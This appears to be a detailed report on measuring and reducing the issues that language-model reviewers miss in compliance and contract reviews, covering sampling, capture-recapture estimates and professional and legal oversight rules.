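A row can also be wrong. Suppose clause 15.3 of the payroll agreement lets the supplier keep backups for seven years "despite clause 11", but the model found the deletion duty in clause 11.2, marked the row "met" and stopped looking. Checking the quotation won't expose the mistake, because clause 11.2 matches the record. It helps to ask a second question for each important row, such as "does anything elsewhere in the contract limit this duty?"

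The log of pages has a similar weakness, because it shows what the model received but not what it reviewed. A second table, with a row for each passage of the contract, would require the model to give a result for every passage. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* gives some support for this approach. One of its systems reviews a scientific paper passage by passage, comparing each with its neighbours and with a running summary of earlier definitions and claims. With this method, GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 31.0% to 55.8%.

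### Issues that arise between clauses

The conflict between clauses 11.2 and 15.3 is easy to miss because each clause makes sense by itself. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *COMPACT*, represent such connections as a *clause graph*, a map in which each clause is a point and each relationship is a labelled link. They build it in three stages:

1. A model breaks each clause into who is bound, whether they must, may or must not act, what the action is, what it applies to and when.
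2. It groups clauses that do related work, such as those about confidentiality. A clause can belong to several groups.
3. It links pairs of clauses with one of six labels: one defines a term in the other, complements it, makes an exception to it, depends on it, conflicts with it or follows it in time.

In the payroll agreement, clause 15.3 would have an exception link to clause 11.2, and the ban on subcontracting would have a conflict link to Annex 3. A human reviewer examined ten of the researchers' graphs and found that 91.4% of the links were correct.

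Singh and colleagues used the graphs to write 4,700 test scenarios based on 633 contracts. Each scenario describes what a company did, and a model must decide whether this complied with a given set of clauses, broke them or fell outside them. In some scenarios a reasonable-sounding excuse hides a breach, and in others lawful conduct looks suspicious. Five small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 34.5% and 56.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing. After training on other scenarios from the same collection, they scored between 73.9% and 78.9%. A legal expert who checked 50 scenarios agreed with 46 of the labels, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

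Training on the contracts helped less with other rules, and on questions about American health-privacy law the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 34.8%. The study also gave the models the relevant clauses, so it tested only how well they judged a combination of clauses. Singh and colleagues describe finding the clauses as an open problem.

A review team could still use the graph to add rows to its coverage record. A contract with 40 clauses has 780 possible pairs, too many for most people to check, but a graph might reduce them to a few dozen links. Each link would become a closed check, such as "does clause 15.3 allow the supplier to keep data that clause 11.2 requires it to delete?" Nobody appears to have measured how many real issues this would find. Reviewers also wouldn't see that a link was missing from the graph, just as they wouldn't see that a requirement was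 missing from the list.

### Running the same model again

The evidence is mixed on whether repeating a review finds problems the first one missed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) pooled up to six reviews from one system that looked for contradictions in scientific papers. The second review usually added the most, and later ones kept finding more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran general-purpose models on them three times, but the repeat runs found no additional errors.

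A second review probably works better in a new session, without the earlier conversation. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, recall fell from 28.3% to 22.7% when a model reviewed the same document again in the same session. Two separate sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of 150 planted errors, compared with 56 for one session.

Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85, but the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the 145 errors for which the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

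### Why eleven models missed the same issues

In the mathematical test in *K2-Horizon*, all 11 models missed the same 72 of the 717 issues. Suppose each model had found half the issues, independently of the others. The expected number missed by all 11 would be:

717 × 0.5¹¹ = 0.35

If the models missed issues independently at their actual rates, the expected number would rise only to about 0.6, and the true number is roughly 120 times that. All 11 models also found the same 32 issues, when fewer than one would be expected if they worked independently.

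The misses are therefore strongly correlated, but this doesn't prove that the models share a defect. Some issues may be hard for any reader, and a few of the 72 may be mistakes in the answer key or findings that the scoring model failed to match. Shared training probably also contributes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors on multiple-choice questions were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer.

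GPT-6 Astra missed 162 issues, and the other ten models together found 90 of them. If the models' misses had been independent, the other ten would have found all but about one. A company that adds a single model should expect to find fewer than 90. The six open models together found 526 issues, while GPT-6 Astra alone found 555, so replacing a weak reviewer with a stronger one can be better than adding several weak ones.

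Comparing models two at a time doesn't show how many issues all of them miss. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 40 issues, and every pair has 10 misses in common. If all three miss the same 10, together they find 75% of the issues. If no issue is missed by all three, together they find 100%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from the pairs. A company should therefore run every candidate on the same documents, using an answer key, and count the issues that they all missed.

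### Choosing the second reviewer

Pooling several systems caught more errors in two tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than the best single model. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as a missing statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Adding more open reviews did not expose these gaps, but a row with the question "does the paper state that it reports every measure?" might have.

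The most useful second reviewer can have a lower score than other candidates. Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, found 57 of Litvak's errors, fewer than several general-purpose models did, but it added more to the best model's results than any other system.

A model that reviews another's work needs a separate test from one that measures how well it answers questions alone. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct. One corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, leaving 762 correct. The other corrected 93 errors and made only 66 correct answers wrong, leaving 813 correct.

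A team can also lose findings when it merges results from several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often rejected it. In a compliance review, a majority vote would similarly discard an issue that only one model reported. It is safer to keep every finding and check it against the file.

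Some teams save time by checking only the rows on which two models disagree. Bui and Mai show the danger of this with 48 reports on electricity forecasts. Two review procedures disagreed on five reports and had equal scores on those five, but checking all 48 showed that each procedure was right on only eight. In a coverage record, two "met" results therefore give some reassurance, but a person should still check a few of the rows where the models agree.

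A human reader may add more variety than another language model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared human reviews of 70 papers with the output of three AI systems. On average, people and AI commented on about seven of the same paragraphs per paper, and people raised nine concerns that no AI system did. People also wrote 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, including its originality. The comparison doesn't establish how many of these comments were correct, but it suggests a way to divide the work. While the models work through the rows, a lawyer who knows the payroll client might notice that the agreement leaves out a service the supplier already provides. The lawyer should read the agreement before seeing the models' results.

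### When a lookup is better than a model

Some rows don't need a language model. A program can check whether every annex named in the contract is attached, or whether each subcontractor appears on the client's approved list. If a register records which documents have replaced others, the program can also check whether a cited document is still in force.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, compared model judges with a register lookup. They took 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced and wrote answers that cited the old versions. Each judge received an answer and summaries of both documents. When given the correct register entry as well, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The lookup alone catches all 48, so the models added nothing on this point.

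The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it wrongly listed 24 old documents as in force. A lookup catches none of these. The table shows how many each judge caught.

| Judge | Summaries only | With the incomplete register | With the register and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
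| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The register made every judge worse on these cases, although the judges still had the evidence of replacement. They passed most of the missed answers without comment. Changing "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" didn't solve the problem. A warning helped most of the judges but also brought back false alarms. With the warning, for example, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 older documents that were still valid, compared with none when it had the register without a warning.

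These results suggest running the lookup and the model separately, then combining their findings. With the incomplete register, the lookup would catch 24 outdated citations, and Gemini, working from the summaries alone, would catch 23 of the other 24. The combined findings would also include six false alarms on the 48 valid older documents. The study covers one collection of technical standards, whose new versions often resemble the old ones, so replaced contracts may be harder for models to spot.

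The same caution probably applies to coverage records. If a second model is given a row that the first marked "met", it may accept the result without searching the contract. Giving it only the questions and the contract avoids this.

### The cost in false alarms and reading time

Higher recall usually means more findings to check. Suppose a record has 200 rows, 20 of which contain issues. One model flags 70% of the issues and 5% of the sound rows, which gives 14 real findings and 9 false alarms. A second model finds 2 more issues and adds 8 more false alarms. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the second model adds 100 minutes of checking, or 50 minutes per extra issue. That is worthwhile for an issue that could lead to a fine, but too long for a missing capital letter.

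Judging by Litvak's figures, the reader's workload can be much higher. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. The 11 systems in the results table made 3,641 comments in total. Finding the 22 errors that the best system missed could therefore mean sorting through about 3,100 more comments, or roughly 140 per error before removing duplicates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some of those comments may describe real problems that were already in the papers. Most of the general-purpose models cost less than eight cents for each error they found, so the reader's time would cost far more than running the models.

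A system that makes more comments doesn't always find more errors. GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and found 66 errors without extra reasoning, but made 512 comments and found 71 errors with it. A buyer should compare how much checking each system's comments require, as well as the share of errors it finds.

False alarms can also wear out the reader's patience. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* examined 283 comments that users of a public review tool had voted down. About 39% were false alarms, 17% were trivial and 15% asked for unreasonable detail. These percentages cover only the disliked comments, and users voted on just 2.5% of all comments, so the percentages don't give the tool's overall false-alarm rate.

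A model's severity labels are a weak basis for choosing which findings to read. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, reviewers from other developers labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of the findings that matched no planted error. A team can instead decide which requirements are critical before the review begins. In the payroll agreement, these might be security, transfers and deletion.

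Checking the "met" rows also takes time. In the 200-row example, the first model leaves 177 rows unflagged. At three minutes each, checking them would take almost nine hours, which may be longer than reading the contract. A reader could instead check every critical row and a random sample of the rest. The sample can also help estimate how many issues remain.

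## How can the number of missed issues be estimated in a live review?

In a live review, nobody has a complete list of the issues, so a team must estimate how many the model missed. It can plant issues and count how many the model finds, have people read a random sample of what the model did not flag, or compare two independent reviews. All three methods are older than language models. Software engineers borrowed planting and comparison from wildlife biology, and lawyers use sampling to check their searches for evidence.

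### The lawyers who expected 75%

Experienced people can be badly wrong about how much they have missed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit with a case file of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages). The lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals kept searching until the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were satisfactory. By "satisfactory" the lawyers meant that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

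Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had not returned. For most requests, under 2% of the file was relevant, so a random sample of the whole file would have contained very few relevant documents. They sampled parts of the file where they expected to find more, and the lawyers judged these documents without knowing where they came from. Average recall across the 40 requests they measured was 20%. This is an upper limit, because the samples covered only part of the file.

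Average precision was 79%, so most of the documents the lawyers saw were useful, but they couldn't see the ones the search had missed. In one search for documents about an accident, the paralegals used the word "accident", but some of the people involved had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The system matched exact words, so the 20% figure can't be applied to current language models. The lawyers' false confidence is still relevant, because someone who reads a model's list of issues also sees only what the model found.

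### Planting issues in a live file

If a team plants issues in a file, it can measure the model's recall on them and assume that the model finds real issues at the same rate. A report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), credits H. D. Mills with proposing this for computer programs. The formula is:

estimated real issues = real issues found ÷ (planted issues found ÷ planted issues)

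Suppose a team plants 20 issues in a copy of a contract file. The model finds 15 of them, along with 45 real issues. Its recall on the planted issues is 75%, so the file has about 45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 real issues, and the model missed about 15 of them.

Twenty planted issues are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the model's recall runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so the model could have missed 6 to 40 real issues. If it had found 75 of 100 planted issues, the range would be about 10 to 23 missed issues. The Air Force report illustrates the same problem with a program that has 100 errors, 20 of them marked. A tester finds 25 errors. The estimated total is 125 if four of these are marked, 100 if five are, and 83 if six are.

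The interval allows for chance but not for planted issues being easier to find than real ones. If the gap were as large as in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test, 75% recall on planted issues would correspond to about 50% on real ones. The file would then have 90 real issues, and the model would have missed 45, which is outside the interval.

The estimate also depends on the mix of easy and hard issues. Suppose the model found all 10 easy planted issues and 5 of the 10 hard ones. If 40 of its 45 real findings are easy and 5 are hard, the estimate is 40 + 10 = 50 real issues. If 25 are easy and 20 are hard, the estimate is 25 + 40 = 65. The Air Force report develops estimates of this kind for errors that testers can sort by difficulty. The tester must still find some of the hard errors, because a category with no findings gets an estimate of zero.

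A planted issue, such as a false deadline, could end up in the contract that the parties sign. If the tool limits how many issues it lists, planted issues may also displace real ones. It is safer to run the actual review on the clean file and use the altered copy only to measure recall.

### Reading a sample of what the model did not flag

In an *elusion sample*, people read a random selection of the unflagged material and count the issues the review missed. This method needs no artificial defects. According to ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, it is supplementing or replacing random samples of the whole collection, partly because those require too much reading when relevant documents are rare.

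If readers find no issue in n random passages, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged passages with an issue is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 300 passages, the limit is just under 1%. In a file with 5,000 unflagged passages, that still allows about 50 with an issue, or 48 if the calculation accounts for the file's fixed size. If the model had reported 40 real issues, each in its own passage, the readers' best guess would be that it missed none, but their sample would also be consistent with 48 misses and a recall of 45%.

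Even checking all of the model's findings can't replace this sample of unflagged items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with identical flagged items. In one case every unflagged item is irrelevant, and in the other every unflagged item is relevant. Someone who reads only the flagged items gets the same evidence in both cases, so they can't rule out the second.

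A low rate of missed items can still amount to a large number. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* ruled on an elusion sample in a 2023 patent case. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents after a repeated search of its emails. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents left over and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the leftover documents would include about 490 relevant ones, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 1,800.

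An additional search found 28 relevant documents, and Favro ordered the company to review the 50 results of another search. Favro notes that parties may agree to stop searching when the rate is below a benchmark such as 2%. In this case, a 2% rate would have meant nearly 12,000 missed documents.

The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample recognise every issue in it. If they recognise only half, finding none in 300 passages puts the upper limit at about 2%, or 100 passages out of 5,000. This is realistic, since the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found only about half of the omissions.

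### Issues that people dismissed

An elusion sample can overstate recall if it leaves out material that a person has wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software leaves 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall seems to be:

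250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

Samples from the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really are, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant. The corrected figure is:

225,000 ÷ (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

A real case showed a similar gap. ACEDS describes a June 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave examined a review where software chose documents for people to read. A sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the reviewers had classified each document, recall was 64%. Reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, and the first sample could not detect those errors.

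In April 2025, the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a plan that relied on an elusion sample alone and required sampling from the full set of documents. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, works for a company that provides such reviews and has advised plaintiffs in that litigation, so his choice of examples may not be neutral, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

In a compliance review, a hurried lawyer may dismiss a correct finding as a false alarm, which is equivalent to wrongly rejecting a document. The team should therefore sample dismissed findings as well as unflagged passages. The sample should also include passages the model never received, because a failed search can leave issues in them.

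### Comparing two independent reviews

*Capture-recapture* began as a way to count animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The Air Force report credits M. Hyman with proposing that the bugs found by two people debugging the same program could serve as the two catches. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date the method's use in software inspections, where people look for faults early in development, to 1992.

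estimated total = first reviewer's findings × second reviewer's findings ÷ findings in common

Suppose a model finds 30 real issues, a lawyer working separately finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The lawyer found 18 of the model's 30 issues, or 60%. If the lawyer also found 60% of all the issues in the file, the total is 24 ÷ 0.60 = 40. The two lists contain 36 different issues, so both reviewers missed about four.

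This estimate says nothing about issues that neither reviewer can detect. If the file had 20 of them, every number that goes into the formula would stay the same:

| | No undetectable issues | 20 undetectable issues |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 30 | 30 |
| Found by the lawyer | 24 | 24 |
| Found by both | 18 | 18 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 40 |
| True total | 40 | 60 |
| Share of issues found by at least one | 90% | 60% |

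Even if every issue is detectable, the estimate will be too low when the same issues are easy for both reviewers, because their lists will overlap too much. Two language models are a risky pair because they tend to miss the same issues. A model and a lawyer who has not seen the model's list are probably a better choice.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the lawyer concentrates on the annexes and the model on the main contract, their lists will overlap less than the formula assumes. Counting two differently worded findings about the same issue as separate issues has a similar effect. If this reduces the number of recognised matches from 18 to 15, the estimate rises from 40 to 48.

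False findings also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of cross-references in a computer-checked mathematical text, calculates the effect when one list is complete and correct. The estimate is then too high by a factor of 1 divided by the other list's precision. In the contract example, six false alarms on the lawyer's list would raise the estimate to 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50. People therefore have to check both lists before applying the formula.

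In software inspections, the estimates have tended to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that the method substantially underestimated, and that no version of it was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. So an estimate of 40 from two reviews is better read as "probably at least 40".

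### Using more than two reviews

With more reviewers, a team can use the number of issues that only one or two of them found. If many issues have a single finder, the next reviewer will probably find new ones too. A formula called Chao2, which biologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, turns this idea into a number:

estimated total = issues seen + ((m − 1) ÷ m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1))

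- m is the number of reviewers.
- f₁ is the number of issues that exactly one reviewer found.
- f₂ is the number of issues that exactly two reviewers found.

If four reviewers find 36 issues, 12 of them found by only one reviewer and 8 by exactly two, the estimated total is 36 + 0.75 × 132 ÷ 18, or about 42.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applied the formula to reviews of scientific papers. A paper's reviewers raised 27 distinct issues between them, 81% of which were each raised by only one reviewer. For a typical paper, the estimated total was about 90, so an author who fixed all 27 might have dealt with less than a third of what further reviewers would raise. Some of the 90 would be matters of taste rather than defects. The estimate also excludes issues that this kind of reviewer would never raise.

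Running one model several times is a cheap way to get more reviews, but the results are hard to interpret. The security company Snyk (2026) had Claude look for vulnerabilities in the same code five times with identical instructions. Of the 161 distinct findings that did not match Snyk's own reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Those 80 would raise the formula's estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities, but many of them may be false alarms. The findings that did match the list were stable across runs, but this doesn't prove that the list is complete, since a model can miss the same vulnerability every time.

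### Stopping rules and statistical guarantees

Someone reading through unflagged material also needs to know when to stop. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes several kinds of stopping rule. Some use the rate at which relevant documents have been turning up to estimate how many remain. Others stop when a statistical test or a confidence bound supports the conclusion that recall has reached a target, such as 95%, and some learn from data when to stop.

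A high recall target requires a lot of reading when the file has few issues. Suppose the target is 95%, a review has found 38 issues, and 5,000 passages remain unread. Two missed issues would put recall at exactly 95%, so the team has to rule out three or more. To do that with 95% confidence, it would have to read about 3,160 random passages and find no issues in them.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any method with a valid guarantee requires reading a number of unflagged items roughly proportional to N ÷ m, where N is the total number of unflagged items and m is the number of misses to be ruled out. This holds even if the method involves reading every flagged item and choosing each new item based on the items already read. Assuming something about where the issues are could reduce the reading, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

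The guarantees also require the team to settle the review procedure and the sampling rule before anyone reads the sample. If readers find an issue, improve the prompt and rerun the model, they need a fresh sample to certify the new version, because they designed it partly to deal with the passages they had already read.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari list compliance audits as a possible use of the method and show how it would work for tools that search a file before a language model reads it. People would sample passages the search did not return and check whether any contained evidence the model needed. The resulting guarantee would cover only the search. The model could still receive the right passage and miss the issue in it, so the team would need another sample to test the model's findings.

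*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* proposes weighing the cost of more reading against its value for the decision that follows. Suppose it costs $500 to read another 100 passages, each passage has a 0.5% chance of containing an issue, and an undiscovered issue costs $2,000 on average. The expected saving is $1,000, which exceeds the $500 cost, so the reading is worthwhile. This method suits routine issues better than rare and very expensive ones, for which both the probability and the cost are largely guesses.

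### Does a review have a fixed population?

Williams objects that statistics of this kind don't apply to model-generated text. A search for relevant documents sorts a fixed collection, which anyone can count and sample. A generated court paper is a single piece of writing, and there is no collection from which to sample the precedents and facts it left out. A judgment about one such paper also doesn't carry over to the next.

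The objection is convincing for court papers, but a compliance review starts from a file that existed before the model wrote anything. The passages in that file are a fixed population, as are the rows of a coverage record, so a team can sample either one regardless of what the model reports.

In the earlier coverage record of 200 rows, the model left 177 unflagged, and 6 of those contained issues. A reader who checked 60 of the 177 at random would find about two issues on average, which gives an estimate of 2 ÷ 60 × 177, or about 6. The record gives the actual number of unflagged rows and the method works, although the reader would find no issues in 8% of such samples.

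Several kinds of issue still fall outside the count:

- *Missing clauses.* A clause that isn't in the contract can't be in a sample of passages. A sample of requirements can reveal it if the list is complete.
- *Conflicts between passages.* If two passages out of 5,000 conflict, a random sample of 300 has only about a 0.4% chance of containing both. Readers would have to compare each sampled passage with the rest of the file.
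- *Documents outside the file.* If nobody uploaded a side letter that changes the payment terms, no sample of the file will include it.
- *Issues that the readers don't recognise.* A reader who doesn't know a rule will count a breach of it as a sound passage.

Using a fixed population therefore addresses only part of Williams's objection. A team can support the statement "at most 1% of the unflagged passages contain an issue that our readers would recognise", but not "the review found 95% of everything wrong with the company's compliance", because it has no way to count all the problems. The estimate also applies only to one file and one run of the model. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its version name stays the same, so last year's estimate may not apply to this year's reviews.

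### How large a sample does a rare issue need?

If one serious issue is hidden in 5,000 unflagged passages, a random sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including it. The table shows how much a team would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one issue, assuming that each hidden issue is in a different passage and that readers recognise every issue they see.

| Hidden issues in 5,000 passages | Passages to read | Time at three minutes each |
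|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 290 | 15 hours |
| 10 | about 1,290 | 65 hours |
| 5 | about 2,250 | 113 hours |
| 2 | about 3,880 | 194 hours |
| 1 | 4,750 | 238 hours |

Reading the whole file would take 250 hours, so sampling saves almost no time when looking for a single issue. Random samples are useful for showing that a review has not missed issues in large numbers, but they are a poor way to find a single clause that could lead to the company losing its licence.

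A team can check the passages where a serious issue is most likely, much as Blair and Maron sampled the parts of the case file that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. If the worst outcome would be an unlawful transfer of personal data, and 200 of the passages deal with transfers, subcontractors or hosting, a lawyer can read all 200 in ten hours. As with Blair and Maron's samples, the results can't be extended to the rest of the material. The lawyer would still miss a permission to send data abroad if the supplier had put it in a clause about backups.

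## What do professional and legal rules require of people who rely on a model's review?

Most current rules make a person responsible for AI-assisted work and require that person to check it, but few require anyone to look for what the model left out.

### New York's court rules

Williams analysed ten sets of documents that govern or guide the use of AI in New York's courts, including court rules, ethics opinions and training materials. The most specific is Part 161, which took effect on 1 June under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Part 161 permits lawyers and parties to prepare court papers with AI and does not require them to disclose it. It also contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt, under which anyone who uses AI must "carefully review" the paper and make sure it contains no fabricated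 cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper, they certify that they have done so.

Suppose a model drafts a brief that cites ten real cases correctly but omits the appeal court decision that settles the question. The lawyer can look up all ten cases, find nothing fabricated and truthfully sign, but may still have breached the general duty of competence, which requires the knowledge and skill reasonably necessary for the matter. But the model rule gives no instructions for finding omissions, and it applies only to papers for a court, so it doesn't cover a contract review for a client.

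Two other New York documents come closer to addressing omissions. An opinion from the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, which could turn up the missing decision. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a bill in the state legislature that would require an affidavit that a person had reviewed the source material and verified what the AI generated. Someone who reads the source material might notice a fact that the model omitted.

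Some of the advice in the New York documents also depends on evidence that lawyers don't have. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and one guide tells legal aid organisations to set their own targets for error rates. Yet the state bar association acknowledges that independent benchmarks are not available. When the court system approves a tool for its own staff, it is confirming that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task.

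Williams argues that institutions are filling this gap with procedures such as policies, training and sign-offs. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. Such a policy is unlikely to do better at catching omitted findings, because they leave a lawyer nothing to look up. Williams studied documents rather than lawyers' behaviour, however, so the study doesn't show how often careful reviews miss something.

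### How much checking does Opinion 512 require?

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less when earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

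In one of the opinion's examples, which closely resembles a compliance review, a lawyer wants AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the other contracts. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the example ignores the consequences of a missed provision and does not require a representative sample. The supplier might also change the model or its settings between the test and the real review. The article accepts such a test for a first sorting of the contracts, but argues that any further reliance should rest on a recent test of the same tool on the same kind of documents.

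These objections are sound, but the example comes closer than anything else in these legal rules to a test for omissions. To measure recall this way, the lawyer would have to read the contracts first, list the provisions that matter and then look for them in the summaries, because checking each statement in a summary against the contract measures only precision. Even if the tool missed nothing in 20 randomly chosen contracts, it could still, at 95% confidence, be missing something in up to about one in seven of the rest.

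### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

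A review tool that regularly missed breaches might count as malfunctioning, so Article 14 could apply to omissions. But the article sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require the overseer to search for missed issues. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since teaching people about it did not significantly reduce the events they missed in Skitka's flight simulator. The article's strictest check doesn't cover omissions either. Two people must normally separately confirm an identification by a remote biometric system, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it, but if the system fails to recognise someone, there is no identification to confirm.

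Enforcement will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show whether human oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement focuses on providers and so gives too little weight to design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26(2) separately requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. Enough time to read the unflagged material would be useful support, but Article 14 does not specify it.

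Many compliance reviews will fall outside these duties because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU product law already regulates. The others belong to areas that Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential services
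- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A tool that checks a company's supplier contracts would normally fall outside the high-risk categories in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also place customs tools that assess whether goods comply with EU law outside the law-enforcement category. These guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

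The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page describes a system that compares a judge's draft decision with the case file and points out facts the draft doesn't address. The Commission doesn't consider this tool high-risk, as long as it doesn't assess credibility or suggest answers, because it improves work that a person has already completed. That is reasonable if the judge has studied the whole file and would do so without the tool. But a judge who expects the tool to catch gaps may read less carefully, and would then have no warning about an overlooked fact that the tool also misses. The Commission warns in its draft guidelines on border control that automation bias can influence a decision even when a person makes it.

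None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for the listed areas were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in the listed areas | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
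| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company could therefore buy a high-risk system in 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly.

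### Audit, financial and nuclear regulators

American audit guidance focuses more on who is responsible for a review than on whether the review is complete. Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, asked audit firms about generative AI for their *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), which is not a rule. The update reports that some firms had left their supervision policies unchanged, as quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *How Auditors Are Currently Using Generative AI* (2024). At those firms, the person who uses the tool remains responsible for the results, and supervisors must review the work as diligently as before.

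The diligence that is enough for supervising a junior auditor may not be enough for a model if the model makes different kinds of errors. A supervisor can ask a junior auditor which files they read and which they found difficult, but may have no similar way to judge where the gaps are in a model's polished list of findings unless the tool also records which files it reviewed.

Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* reports that firms see a possible future use for AI in checking whether audit documentation meets all the relevant requirements. A supervisor would still need to know how often the tool wrongly marks a requirement as met.

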